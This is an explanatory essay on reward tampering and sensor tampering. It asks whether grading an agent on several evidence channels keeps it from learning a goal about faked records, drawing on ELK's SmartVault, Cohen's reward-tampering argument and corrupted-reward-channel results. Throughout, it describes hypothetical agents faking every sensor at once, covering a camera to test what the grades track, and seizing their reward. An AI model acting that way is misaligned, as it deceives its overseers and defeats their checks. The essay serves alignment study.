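# Whether more evidence sources make a record-pointing goal harder to learn or only enlarge the record

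## What it means for a learned goal to point at a record

Many AI systems are trained by reinforcement learning, in which the system acts, a grading procedure scores the result, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the system to act more often in ways that scored well. The score is usually based on evidence of the outcome the designers care about, such as camera footage, the output of an automatic check or a person's rating, rather than on the outcome itself. Each source of evidence is a *channel*, and what a channel reports is its *record*. An agent that acts in the same world as its channels can interfere with them. For example, a camera shows a tidy room whether someone has tidied the room or taped a photograph of a tidy room over the lens.

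An agent can learn either of two goals from the same grades. The *intended goal* is the outcome in the world that the designers want. A *record-pointing goal* is about the record used for grading, so a faked record satisfies it. Designers can try to prevent the record-pointing goal by grading the agent on several sources of evidence at once. This may make that goal more complicated and so less likely to be learned, or it may only enlarge the record, which the agent can still fake as a whole.

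### The vault and its channels

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, centres on an imaginary building, the SmartVault, which holds a diamond. The vault has too many sensors and actuators for a person to operate well, so an AI system operates it. The core of the system is a predictor, which takes in past camera footage and a candidate sequence of actions and predicts the footage the camera would show if the vault carried out those actions. People judge whether predicted footage looks good, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and a search procedure looks through many action sequences for one that the second model scores highly.

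No step in that loop checks the pedestal itself. An action sequence that stops a thief and one that swaps the diamond for a replica can lead to the same predicted footage, and the sequences are too complicated for people to follow directly. Christiano and colleagues consider the natural response of installing more sensors, perhaps many cameras that watch each other. In a footnote, they count a person who visits the vault and writes a report as another sensor.

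Suppose the vault has three channels. A camera films the pedestal, a pressure plate under the diamond registers its weight, and a human inspector visits each evening and files a report. An *aggregation rule* turns the three readings into a single grade. Here the rule is "all positive," meaning the agent earns a good grade only if all three readings indicate success. The three readings taken together under that rule form the *composite record*.

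| What happens | Camera | Plate | Inspector | Intended goal met? | Composite record good? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays and nobody tampers | good | good | good | yes | yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in plain view | bad | bad | bad | no | no |
| A thief takes it while the camera replays old footage | good | bad | bad | no | no |
| A thief takes it and every channel still reports success | good | good | good | no | yes |

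The intended goal and the composite record give different results only in the last row. One way to reach that row is *coordinated tampering*, which means interfering with enough channels at once that the combined grade is good although the outcome is not. If the camera had been the only channel, the replayed footage would have been enough.

### What makes a goal point one way or the other

Yudkowsky's *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data* (2016) illustrates the difference with a simpler case, in which a teacher shows an AI system strawberries through a webcam and labels them. The teacher's labels refer to the object in front of the webcam, which causes the image. The system might instead learn that they refer to a certain arrangement of pixels, and it could then meet its goal by holding a picture of a strawberry up to the lens. Yudkowsky proposed distinguishing the two goals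 by giving the system the ability to spoof its own senses and seeing whether it still pursues only the goal that concerns the cause, so a system that has never had the chance to spoof its senses hasn't been tested in this way.

An agent's goal, in this section, is the standard by which it ranks plans before carrying them out. That standard can differ from the formula the designers use for grading. In a common reinforcement learning design, one part of the system proposes actions and another, the value function, learns to estimate how well they will turn out. *Reward Function Design* explains that such a system generally evaluates complex plans with the learned value function, not the true reward function. Training makes the value function approximate the reward function, but the two diverge in situations unlike those of training, and an inventive plan is likely to create such a situation.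 The designers' grading rule alone therefore does not determine what the agent's goal points at. The agent could have learned to rank plans by the diamond or by the composite record, and either standard would have guided it well on every plan it tried in training.

### How training selects among goals that fit

A goal can be treated as a hypothesis about what the grades track, in the form of a rule that takes a full account of what happened and returns "success" or "failure". The training data are a list of graded cases, and many rules match every grade on any finite list. Christiano and colleagues mention an absurd one, which is to answer correctly unless the year is 2022 and then to say "banana". They were writing in December 2021, so no training case could have contradicted it. They set the rule aside because they expected realistic regularisation, which discourages needlessly complicated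 solutions, to eliminate it.

Whatever in a training procedure settles the choice among hypotheses that fit the data equally well is its *inductive bias*. It can come from the architecture of the network, from the optimisation algorithm, or from an explicit penalty that the designers add to the training objective. A penalty on complexity, for instance, favours hypotheses that take fewer bits to specify. Bayes' rule gives an idealised picture of how data and bias combine. Write I for the hypothesis that the grades track the diamond, R for the hypothesis that they track the composite record, and D for the training data:

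P(I | D) / P(R | D) = [P(D | I) / P(D | R)] × [P(I) / P(R)]

The first factor on the right compares how well the two hypotheses fit the data, and the second is the bias. If both hypotheses predict every grade perfectly, the first factor equals 1 and training leaves the odds unchanged. Suppose, for example, that the bias favours I by 8 to 1. After ten thousand more nights on which the diamond stays put and all three channels report success, the odds will still be 8 to 1. Gradient descent, the algorithm that adjusts a neural network in small steps to reduce its error, does not calculate this formula, but when two solutions have equal error on every case, the error likewise gives no basis for moving from one to the other.

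An agent with either goal ranks the same plans highest as long as it cannot tamper successfully. A weak agent can get good readings from the camera, the plate and the inspector only by keeping the diamond where it is. Once the agent can manipulate all three channels, some available plans produce good readings even though the diamond is gone. Only an agent with the record-pointing goal counts those plans as successes. Yudkowsky, in *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* (2016), described the same sequence for a system that understands strawberries during development and only later comes to understand the psychology of the person who labels them, so the trouble first appears when the system is already highly capable.

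Designers could try to distinguish the two hypotheses by including tampering in the training data. If they notice the tampering, they grade the case as a failure. But they noticed it through some channel, so the composite record was also bad, and both hypotheses predict the grade. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) make a more general argument in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*. An agent that receives a large reward as a sign that something in the world is satisfactory may conclude that what was satisfactory was the sending of the reward itself, and no observation can refute that conclusion. Their result is about a formal, idealised agent and, as they state, needs a few assumptions. It also concerns what the data can rule out, while the rival hypothesis's prior probability depends on the inductive bias.

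### The direct translator and the human simulator

Christiano and colleagues studied this tie in a component that answers questions, which they call a *reporter*. They reason that the predictor's internal state must hold more information than its output reveals. If the predictor correctly forecasts footage of a diamond because a thief is going to rig the camera, the rigging must be represented somewhere in the computation that produced the forecast. The reporter would be attached to the predictor, read its internal state, and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People would train the reporter on simple cases, in which a weak AI operates the vault, any tampering is obvious, and they can be sure of the right answer.

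To work out what the reporter might learn, "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" supposes that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables with arrows showing which depend on which. The human's network might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values like "inside the vault" or "in a robber's pack". The predictor's network might have no such variable, only variables for what occupies each point in space.

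One reporter they describe, the *direct translator*, maps the predictor's variables onto the human ones. It goes through the points in space, finds the diamond, and returns the human value that matches the diamond's position. Its answer expresses the model's belief about the diamond in human terms. The *human simulator* takes only the action sequence and the observed and predicted footage, and works out what a person would conclude from that evidence. With three channels, the evidence would also include the plate's reading and the inspector's report.

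The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* compares two reporters, the human simulator and the direct translator, on a pair of worlds with identical footage. The diamond is safe in the first world, but in the second someone has stolen it and hacked the camera to hide the theft. When asked whether the diamond is still on the pedestal, the human simulator answers "yes" in both worlds, while the direct translator answers "yes" in the first and "no" in the second. If the people labelling the training cases make no mistakes, the two reporters give the same answers on all of those cases and so have the same training error. Christiano and colleagues write that it is not obvious which of them gradient descent would find.

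A reporter becomes part of a goal when a search procedure uses its answers to choose plans. A search guided by the direct translator looks for plans that keep the diamond in the vault. A search guided by the human simulator looks for plans after which a person who had seen all the evidence would *think* the diamond was in the vault. This second goal points at the record and uses a fairly sophisticated rule, human judgment, to combine the evidence in it. A person who saw a diamond on camera and a reading of zero from the plate would suspect the camera, so faking one channel might well fail, whereas three consistent fakes would give that person no reason for suspicion.

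### What an added channel might do

A pressure plate catches some thefts that a camera misses, but people disagree about how adding one affects the goal that the agent learns.

The argument that adding evidence sources helps starts from a structural difference between the two goals. The intended goal concerns the diamond and stays the same however many instruments the designers point at it. The record-pointing goal concerns the instruments, so it changes with each one they add. With a camera alone, the target is a certain kind of image. With the plate and the inspector added, the target is a certain combination of image, electrical signal and written report, along with a rule for combining them. If the inductive bias favours simple hypotheses, each further channel should make the record-pointing goal harder to learn without affecting the intended one. The diamond also provides a single explanation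 for why three such different devices keep agreeing.

On the opposing view, the designers have already combined all the readings into one grade, and a goal such as "make the grade good" or "make every channel report success" covers thirty channels as easily as three. A capable agent must already model its channels to predict what they will report, so it need not learn to describe each one from scratch. Yudkowsky takes this view in an aside. He imagines one person who presses a button whenever a strawberry appears, and a second overseer who can override the button if the strawberry is fake. In his view, the agent would model the second overseer too, and then manipulate or bypass that person. More overseers would give the agent more to bypass but would not change what its goal points to.

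Whether extra evidence channels make a record-pointing goal harder to learn depends largely on whether the goal has to describe each channel separately or can refer to the place where their readings are combined. This is a question of description length, the number of bits needed to specify each goal given what the agent's world model already contains.

### Complexity of the goal and difficulty of the tampering

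People on both sides may say that extra channels make the record-pointing goal "costlier", which can mean two things. *Hypothesis cost* is how complex the goal is to learn, and it affects how likely training is to produce an agent with that goal. *Execution cost* is the effort, resources and risk of discovery involved in faking the record, and it affects what an agent does once it has the goal.

The length of a goal's description and the difficulty of carrying it out can vary independently. If a thousand identical cameras surrounded the diamond, each with its own guard and power supply, faking all of them would be a huge undertaking, yet "every camera shows a diamond" is hardly longer than "the camera shows a diamond". By contrast, a single inspector might have complex, unusual standards that take many pages to describe, but if he files his reports through an unprotected computer, an agent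 could forge one with a few keystrokes. Adding channels also doesn't have to make faking harder, since one replica of the right appearance and weight might get past the camera, the plate and the inspector together.

When a record is hard to fake, an agent's behavior may also not reveal which goal it has. If faking three channels is harder than guarding the diamond, an agent with the record-pointing goal will guard the diamond, because that is the easiest way to get three good readings. It will behave like an agent with the intended goal until faking becomes easier than guarding. Even if the record-pointing goal is easy to learn, tampering may not follow, because an agent that learns it may never have the means to act on it.

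Christiano and colleagues' doubts about extra sensors are mostly practical. They think it sensible to set up many independent sensors, but warn that this may fail against a sufficiently sophisticated system carrying out complex plans. They also consider it dangerous and unstable to need ever more sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI. They discuss complexity separately, asking whether a penalty on complicated reporters would steer training away from the human simulator. A vault can do well on one count and badly on the other, since its sensors might be almost impossible to fake while the agent running it had learned to care only about their readings.

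## Why the combined record fits the training data

A learned goal has to match the training grades before its simplicity can count in its favour. The composite record matches them by construction. If f stands for the aggregation rule, then in every episode:

grade = f(camera, plate, inspector)

The hypothesis "the grades track f(camera, plate, inspector)" is this same equation, so it predicts every grade correctly, even when a sensor has broken or a thief has fooled one. If the designers add a fourth channel, f changes, and the hypothesis with the new f also fits perfectly. The intended goal predicts a grade correctly only when the combined readings agree with the facts about the diamond.

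### Four episodes under two rules

Disagreement between channels rules out some hypotheses. The four illustrative episodes below are graded under both "all positive" and "majority," which gives a good grade when at least two of the three readings are good.

| Episode | Camera | Plate | Inspector | "All positive" grade | "Majority" grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond present, every channel working | good | good | good | good | good |
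| Diamond absent, every channel working | bad | bad | bad | bad | bad |
| Diamond absent, thief spoofs only the camera | good | bad | bad | bad | bad |
| Diamond present, camera dead | bad | good | good | bad | good |

Each hypothesis about what the grades track makes a certain number of errors on these episodes:

| What the grades supposedly track | Errors under "all positive" | Errors under "majority" |
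|---|---|---|
| Camera reading | 1 | 2 |
| Plate reading | 1 | 0 |
| Inspector's report | 1 | 0 |
| All three readings good | 0 | 1 |
| At least two readings good | 1 | 0 |
| Diamond present | 1 | 0 |

Under "all positive," the episode with the spoofed camera rules out the camera's record, and the one with the dead camera rules out the plate's and the inspector's. Under "majority," the plate's and the inspector's records still fit, but only because neither channel failed in these four episodes. If the plate alone stuck at "good" after a theft, that episode would rule out the plate's record, and a mistake by the inspector alone would rule out his. With enough varied faults, the grades rule out every goal that points at a single channel, but they can never rule out the composite that matches the rule in use. An agent that fits the grades therefore won't be satisfied by fooling the camera alone.

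The dead camera also counts against the intended goal under "all positive," because the designers grade the episode as a failure even though the diamond is where they want it. If they realise that the camera has died, they can change the grade. But they would learn this from the plate and the inspector, so they would in effect be using a new rule that makes an exception when the other channels contradict the camera. The composite under the new rule would again fit every grade.

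### The near and far models of reward

Cohen and colleagues argue that the problem remains even if the evidence is never wrong. Cohen explains their central example in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that is an accurate measure of how good the world is. A camera films the display, a program reads the number from the image, and the agent receives that number as its reward. In what Cohen calls the *distal* (far) model, reward equals the number on the box, while in the *proximal* (near) model, it equals the number in the camera's image. If nothing has ever come between the box and the camera, both models fit all past rewards equally well.

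The agent can test the far and near models by holding a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the lens. Its reward will be the number on the paper, which contradicts the far model. No such test can contradict the near model, because the reward always arrives through the camera. From then on, according to The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, the agent would try to maximise the number its camera sees.

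A near model can refer to any point between the world and the agent. Cohen mentions the number sent down the wire after the program has read the image. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) likewise distinguishes tampering with the information that a reward function receives from tampering with the function itself. In the vault, an agent could fake the three readings or rewrite the program that combines them. "The readings satisfy the rule" and "the program outputs 'good'" are therefore two record-pointing hypotheses, and both fit every training grade.

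The aggregation rule affects how easily an agent could run Cohen's test on the vault. Under "all positive," the agent can run it without faking anything, by putting a cloth over the camera while the diamond sits on its pedestal. The grade will be bad even though the diamond is still there, as expected if grades track the composite record rather than the diamond. Under "majority," the agent would have to block two channels to get the same result. So "all positive" makes a false success harder to produce, but it also makes it easier for the agent to discover that the grades depend on the instruments.

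Cohen and colleagues' conclusion depends on six assumptions, which Cohen (2022), in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, restates and defends:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent generates hypotheses about its unknown environment at least as well as a person does.
2. It is likely to understand the costs and benefits of learning, and to plan rationally in light of them.
3. It is not likely to have a large inductive bias against the near model and in favour of the far one.
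4. An experiment that separates the two models costs little according to both of them.
5. If no theoretical argument could conceivably rule out an achievement, an agent with a rich enough set of actions can probably manage it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent is likely to beat a weaker one in a game that it is possible to win.

The fifth and sixth assumptions concern whether the agent could seize control of its reward once it wanted to. Extra channels are most relevant to the third assumption, which Cohen thinks can fail. For an agent that has only ever seen chessboards, "reward comes from winning at chess" is far simpler than the near model, which includes planet Earth, a computer simulating chess games, and a memory cell that stores the result. Such an agent would dismiss the near model without testing it. Cohen expects most economically useful agents to be different because they must already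 model cameras and computers in detail, so the near model would add little to what they have to describe. He gives a deliberately optimistic 25% chance that the third assumption fails for at least 35% of the extremely advanced agents run by people who aren't trying to avoid his argument, and a 3% chance that it fails for at least 90% of them.

The hosts of Hear This Idea asked Cohen whether designers could cover the camera during training and tell the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen supposed they would tell it by pressing a button. The far model would stay the same, while the near model would become "what the camera sees, as long as nobody has pressed the button." He thought this might make the near model a bit more complex. He allowed that designers might repeat such moves until the agent never considered the near model, and said he would like people to investigate whether that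 is reasonable. His argument therefore allows that added evidence could help by making the near model more complex.

Cohen is more doubtful that the content of richer evidence would help. His essay considers an agent that also receives human ratings of hypothetical histories. People read a sequence of actions and observations and estimate how good the resulting world would be, but they could not recognise a sequence that secretly launches other programs to keep the observations looking normal. The agent would have to learn to judge worlds as the human simulator does, by what a person would conclude from that evidence. The near model expands to include the ratings as a new channel.

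The main published objection is that an agent trained by reward need not try to get reward. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted online, summarises a dispute between the writers TurnTrout and Gwern. TurnTrout holds that the premises needed to conclude that reward is the target are too narrow to apply to future systems, while Gwern holds that it is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Cohen's critics also point out that people don't generally try to maximise their own dopamine. He replies that many human desires are innate, so humans are poor evidence about systems that get their goals from reward alone. He also describes an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, fifty times each. To do well, it must use its first attempts to work out what produces reward. His critics answered that a person would start from prior ideas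 about what counts as success and revise them. Cohen considers this the same behaviour described differently.

The video-game argument is persuasive for agents that keep learning from reward after deployment. It is weaker for an agent that acquires a lasting goal during training and never runs an experiment like the one with the paper, because both models still fit everything that agent has seen. Cohen accepts a version of this exception. He expects an agent that knows it has stopped receiving rewards to pursue a weighted average of the two models, since it has no way to test them against each other.

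### What grading errors cost the intended goal

Unlike the magic box, real channels make mistakes, and mistaken grades break the tie in favour of the record. Cohen makes this point about a system that learns which statements are true from human labels. A single wrong label contradicts the hypothesis that the labels track truth, but not the hypothesis that they track what a person would judge true.

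A *two-part code* measures how much such mistakes matter. To transmit a list of grades, a sender could first describe a hypothesis and then list corrections for the cases it gets wrong. The total number of bits is

L(H) + L(D | H)

where L(H) is the length of hypothesis H and L(D | H) is the length of the corrections it needs on the data D. The best hypothesis has the shortest total. If each hypothesis has a prior probability of 2 to the power −L(H), this comparison is Bayes' rule in logarithmic form, and each bit of difference doubles the odds. For a hypothesis that is wrong at random in a fraction e of N cases, the corrections take about

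N × [−e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)] bits

Suppose a single channel reads wrongly 1% of the time. Over 10,000 episodes, the intended goal mispredicts about 100 grades, and correcting them takes about 808 bits. A goal that points at the record needs no corrections. If the designers instead take the majority of three such channels with independent errors, the grade is wrong only when at least two channels fail together, which has a probability of 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.0003. The intended goal then mispredicts about three grades, and correcting them takes only about 39 bits.

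| Grading procedure (illustrative) | Wrong grades per 10,000 episodes | Correction bits for the intended goal |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 100 | 808 |
| Majority of three, independent errors | 3 | 39 |
| Majority of three, a tenth of each channel's errors shared by all | 12 | 138 |
| "All positive" with three channels, diamond present throughout | 297 | 1,929 |

With one channel, the intended goal has the shorter total only if its description is more than 808 bits shorter than the record's. With a majority of three, 39 bits is enough. Extra channels can therefore help the intended goal by making the grades more accurate, even if they don't make the composite record longer to describe. The benefit shrinks quickly when channels make the same mistakes, as the third row shows.

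The choice of rule matters just as much. When errors are independent, "all positive" grades a theft as a success only about once in a million thefts, because all three channels would have to fail at once. But an error in any one channel makes it grade a real success as a failure, so with the diamond in place, the rule produces about three times as many wrong grades as a single channel, and the intended goal needs more than twice as many correction bits.

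All these figures assume that the record-pointing hypothesis can use the readings themselves, but an agent choosing a plan doesn't have the readings yet and must predict them. If the camera fails at random, an agent trying to get a good reading can't foresee the failures any better than one trying to protect the diamond, so both will mispredict the same grades. The record has an advantage only when the agent can predict some of the errors, for example because the lens fogs up on cold nights. Suppose the agent can identify in advance the nights on which 50 of the 100 errors occur, while the other 50 are random. The record then needs about 454 correction bits and the intended goal about 808, an advantage of about 354 bits for the record.

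A more capable agent can predict more of its channels' errors, so the same grades may favour the record more strongly as the agent improves. It can best predict the errors it causes itself. For example, an agent might fake every channel in one episode out of 10,000, with the channels accurate in all the others. If the designers grade the faked episode as a success, the intended goal needs about 15 extra bits to account for that grade. On the two-part accounting, this one episode shifts the odds towards the record by a factor of about 27,000.

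Those odds apply to an ideal Bayesian learner. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, loosely compare a neural network's tendency to favour some configurations to a Bayesian prior. They note that networks update imperfectly on new data and warn against over-interpreting Bayesian results for practical agents. The direction of the effect is more reliable than its size, because a predictable grading error pushes training towards the record and away from the diamond.

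### When several sources identify the true reward

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives conditions under which several sources of evidence let an agent learn the true reward. In the paper's model, every state has a true reward, and a corruption function determines what reward the agent observes there. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading.

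The paper first proves that if any true reward and any corruption are possible, no agent can reduce its worst-case regret below half that of the worst possible agent. An agent's *regret* is the true reward it misses compared with an agent that knew the facts from the start. The proof pairs each world with another in which good and bad states trade places and the corruption hides the exchange. The agent observes the same rewards in both worlds, so any behavior that does well in one does badly in the other. In the robot example, the robot can't tell whether the high reward it observes in the shower is a faulty reading or a sign that the shower is the best place in the house.

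Everitt and colleagues then suppose that at most q states are corrupt. This limit isn't enough in ordinary reinforcement learning, because the agent learns a state's reward only while in that state. If standing in the shower produces a falsely high reading, no other observation contradicts it. They construct environments in which an agent that maximises observed reward has nearly the worst possible regret. An agent that wants the true reward and treats the observed reward only as evidence does just as badly.

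The result changes when the agent can learn about a state from elsewhere, which Everitt and colleagues call *decoupled* reinforcement learning. The robot could ask a person in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is good. It could also learn from stories, or from careful human evaluations back in the laboratory. Everitt and colleagues assume that whether a piece of evidence is corrupt depends on where the agent receives it, not on which state it describes. They prove that the agent can learn the true reward of every state in finite expected time if, for each state, at least one of two conditions holds:

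- the agent can observe its reward from some state that is known to be safe from corruption;
- the agent can observe its reward from more than 2q states.

The second condition works by majority vote. With at least 2q + 1 observations and at most q of them wrong, at least q + 1 are right, and the right ones all agree. Under the same conditions, an agent that maximises expected true reward eventually has zero average regret per step. Everitt and colleagues conclude that agents that use multiple sources of evidence are likely to be the safest, because they meet these conditions most easily.

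If each channel in the vault counts as one source, three channels are enough when at most one is corrupt. Tolerating two corrupt channels takes five, and tolerating three takes seven. But an agent that can corrupt every channel it can reach may raise the number of corrupt channels, q, as fast as the designers add new ones. Three instruments may also count as fewer than three sources, because corruption in the decoupled model depends on where the agent receives evidence. A single corrupt location could falsify everything the agent learns there. Everitt and colleagues warn that a highly intelligent agent learning from a supervisor's actions might find a state in which all the available evidence indicates that the state is excellent.

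This result is compatible with Cohen and colleagues' argument because the bound q is an assumption, which the agent doesn't learn from its observations. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that, without such assumptions, an agent can't distinguish a world with no corruption from one in which every source is corrupt in a consistent way. The bound rules out the second world in advance, and designers would need a reason beyond the agent's observations to believe that it holds, such as a physical barrier around some of the channels. The result also concerns an agent that already wants the true reward and only has to find out what it is. Training might instead produce an agent that wants good readings, and such an agent could know exactly which channels were corrupt and still prefer the plan that corrupts them all.

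## How much each added channel lengthens the description of the record

How much an added channel lengthens the record-pointing goal depends on the code used to measure description length. One code might count the parameters of a neural network, and another the symbols in a computer program. A natural code for an agent's goals can refer to anything in the agent's world model, so a goal about the camera's reading only has to point to the right variable. Short descriptions are scarce in any fixed code, since at most 2^k hypotheses can have descriptions of k bits or fewer (*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, 2026).

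### Three descriptions of one record

Suppose an agent's world model has 2^20 variables, a little over a million. A *pointer* is a number that picks out one of them. It takes 20 bits, because 20 yes-or-no choices single out one item among 2^20. Suppose also that the intended goal takes 200 bits to describe. The model may have no single variable for "the diamond is in the vault", so the description may have to combine several. 200 bits is enough for seven pointers and 60 bits of instructions for combining what they point to. These figures are all illustrative.

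The most literal description of the composite record lists every channel, at 20 bits each. It also needs a few bits for the rule that all the readings must be good, which the example ignores. Ten channels take 200 bits, the same as the intended goal, and eleven take 220. If each extra bit halves a hypothesis's prior probability, the diamond and the list are equally probable at ten channels, and the diamond is about a million times more probable at eleven. The order of the list doesn't matter, so a more compact code could save some bits and move the crossing point to twelve channels, but the list would still grow with every channel.

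The agent could instead describe the channels by their role, as in "every reading the grader uses is good". This description needs one pointer to the grader and a fixed rule for finding the grader's inputs and checking them. If the pointer takes 20 bits and the rule takes 15, the description is 35 bits long, whether the grader has three inputs or three hundred.

A pointer to the final score is shorter still. The grader turns all the readings into one number, and if the world model has a variable for that number, 20 bits specify the goal however many channels feed into the score.

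| Channels (illustrative costs in bits) | List of every channel | "Every reading the grader uses" | Final score | Intended goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 35 | 20 | 200 |
| 3 | 60 | 35 | 20 | 200 |
| 10 | 200 | 35 | 20 | 200 |
| 11 | 220 | 35 | 20 | 200 |
| 30 | 600 | 35 | 20 | 200 |

Training could produce a record-pointing goal in any of these forms. The prior probability of getting one is roughly the sum of the probabilities of each form, and the form with the shortest description contributes most of that sum. Going from three channels to thirty makes the list 540 bits longer, but if the agent can point to the score, the total probability hardly changes. Designers who add channels to lengthen the description are therefore assuming that the agent has no short way to refer to them.

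The 200-bit figure is also an assumption. If the world model had a single variable for the diamond's presence, the intended goal would take 20 bits to describe, the same as the final score, regardless of the number of channels.

Even an agent limited to lists might not need the whole list. On the two-part accounting, over 10,000 episodes, correcting one wrong grade takes about 15 bits and correcting two takes about 27. Including a 20-bit pointer to a channel therefore shortens the description only if that channel alone decided at least two grades. Suppose the designers add 27 cameras to the vault's three channels, and the new cameras never disagree with the old channels during training. The shortest list that fits the grades still has three entries. An agent that learned this list could achieve its goal by faking only those three channels, and the other 27 would then expose the theft. In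 that case the extra cameras protect the diamond by catching the agent, not by making its goal harder to learn.

### Predicting one sensor and predicting all of them

In the Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*, Paul Christiano gives a general reason to expect the description to stay short. He considers a proposal in which people see readings from extra sensors before they label the training cases. He worries that the reporter becomes a better human simulator, one that predicts the readings of all the sensors and then gives the answer a person would infer from them. The AI might easily discover the extra sensors by noticing them or by learning what the designers did in the past. If so, he writes, predicting all the sensors "need not be much more complex" than predicting one. The AI also doesn't have to know exactly which sensors exist, because when in doubt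 it can predict what a sensor would show and imagine giving that reading to the person.

The argument works because a goal doesn't have to store information that the agent can look up. Suppose the world model can compute the view from any point in the room. Specifying one camera's view then takes six numbers for its position and orientation, or 60 bits at 10 bits each. A goal that stored these numbers for 30 cameras would take 1,800 bits. A goal of the form "find the cameras and make each of them show a diamond" stores none of them, because the agent can get them from the room whenever it needs them. Each further camera then requires some computation during the episode but adds nothing to the description.

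This works only if one method of prediction covers many sensors. A method for working out camera views covers every camera, but the agent needs a second method to predict what a seismograph will record. If its world model already contains one, perhaps because the agent had to predict ground vibrations for other reasons, the goal's description needs only a pointer to it. Otherwise the first seismograph adds a lot to the description and later ones add little. Description length would then grow with the number of *kinds* of channel, which is slower than growing with the number of channels.

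Christiano remarks that the AI can guess when in doubt, but a wrong guess can also make it mispredict the grade. Suppose the vault contains an old camera that the grader ignores. An agent whose goal covers "every camera in the room" will mispredict the grade whenever the old camera fails and the others don't. A wrong guess therefore causes more errors the more often the doubtful instruments disagree with the real channels. Christiano's own case is favourable because his reporter learns from situations that people can judge correctly, where evidence from one more sensor would rarely change the answer.

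Christiano presents the claim as a possibility. The post describes situations in which proposals would fail, and he says he isn't trying to find the most probable failures or estimate their probability. His argument refutes the idea that more sensors *must* make the record much more complex, but it doesn't establish how often they do.

### When the description does grow

Listing the channels is the shortest description of the record only when the agent has neither a variable for the score nor a short way to refer to the channels as a group.

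Channels of different kinds are harder to group. Suppose the designers judge the vault by a camera, the weight of each van that leaves the site, an insurer's quarterly letter and a phone call from a neighbour. In the agent's world model, these four might have nothing in common except that the designers consult them, so an agent that knows nothing about the designers would have to list them one by one. By contrast, if the model stores thirty identical cameras together, "cameras 1 to 30" takes one pointer and about five more bits for the number 30.

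An agent may also lack a variable for the score. In many reinforcement learning systems, the score goes only to the optimisation algorithm, which runs on a computer that the agent may not model. Cohen's chess-playing agent, which has only encountered chessboards, is an extreme case. But an agent that has read about how people train AI systems can represent "the score they will give this episode" without observing one. This obstacle is probably greatest for agents with narrow knowledge and smallest for the capable agents that could fake a whole set of channels.

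Timing could matter for the same reason. If an agent settles on a goal early in training, before it has learned anything about graders, that goal can't yet point to the score. A record-pointing goal would have to refer to images, weights and reports, and more channels would lengthen it. Whether this favours the diamond depends on how early the agent learns to represent diamonds, since its early world model may also lack a good description of the intended goal. A goal formed early might also change once the agent learns about the score.

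The agent also can't look up the location of a sensor that the designers hide or move between episodes. If its goal covers the sensor by location, the agent has to guess where the sensor is.

An irregular aggregation rule also lengthens the list. If the grade is a weighted average and each weight takes 8 bits, every channel adds 28 bits instead of 20, and the list becomes longer than the description of the intended goal at eight channels. A pointer to the final score still takes 20 bits, because the grader applies the weights.

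### Penalties on complexity and computation

Christiano and colleagues ask whether designers could steer training towards the direct translator, which reports what the predictor believes about the diamond, by penalising some property of the human simulator. The most obvious candidate is complexity, because the human simulator has to contain a whole model of how a person reasons about the vault, while the direct translator only has to specify how each human concept appears in the predictor. The gap should be widest for a reporter that answers one narrow kind of question, such as where diamonds are, because the direct translator then needs only a few concepts but the human simulator still needs the entire human model. In practice, designers could penalise complexity through weight decay, which keeps a network's parameters small, or early stopping, which ends training before the network has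 fitted more complicated patterns.

Christiano and colleagues' counterexample is a very large predictor that represents the world in terms of low-level physics. The human model stays the same size as the predictor grows, but translation may get longer. More and more layers separate the predictor's variables from everyday objects, starting with rigid bodies, then molecules, atoms and fields. Each layer makes it more complicated to get from those variables to a fact such as how many people are in the room, until simulating the human is simpler than translating. Christiano and colleagues concede that the example isn't particularly realistic and that the physical world has only finite complexity, but they find it plausible that translation is already complicated for existing deep learning models.

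In the pointer example, the 200 bits assumed for the intended goal could rise as the agent's world model becomes more detailed. But the pointer to the score would get only slightly longer, since a world model a thousand times larger adds only about 10 bits to each pointer.

More channels could raise or lower the complexity penalty. The human simulator has to contain what a person would conclude from each new instrument's readings, which adds little for a pressure plate and more for a seismograph that only a specialist can interpret. But a predictor that must forecast many more kinds of reading may need a finer model of the vault, which would lengthen the direct translator. An agent that has already learned to predict the inspector's reports would also avoid most of the penalty, because its world model contains a model of the inspector and its goal can point to the report.

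A penalty on computation time looks more promising. The human simulator must work through the person's reasoning about all the evidence to answer even one question. The direct translator can reuse inferences the predictor has already made, and that saving may grow as the predictor grows. Christiano and colleagues' counterexample is a training set whose inference problems are too easy. If reasoning as the person does takes a fixed, modest amount of work, a sufficiently large predictor again makes translation slower. They consider this counterexample more hopeful than the earlier ones because designers might be able to make the inference problems hard enough to favor the direct translator.

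A channel can add running time even if it adds nothing to the description. A human simulator that covers 30 cameras has to obtain 30 readings and reason about them together. If the predictor already forecasts those cameras, only the reasoning takes extra computation. If it doesn't, the reporter also has to work out each view itself. In *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*, Christiano doubts that the extra work would be large compared with what the original human simulator already does. His doubt is reasonable for a few sensors, since reasoning like a person probably takes more computation than working out their readings, but it is weaker for thousands of sensors that each need a separate calculation.

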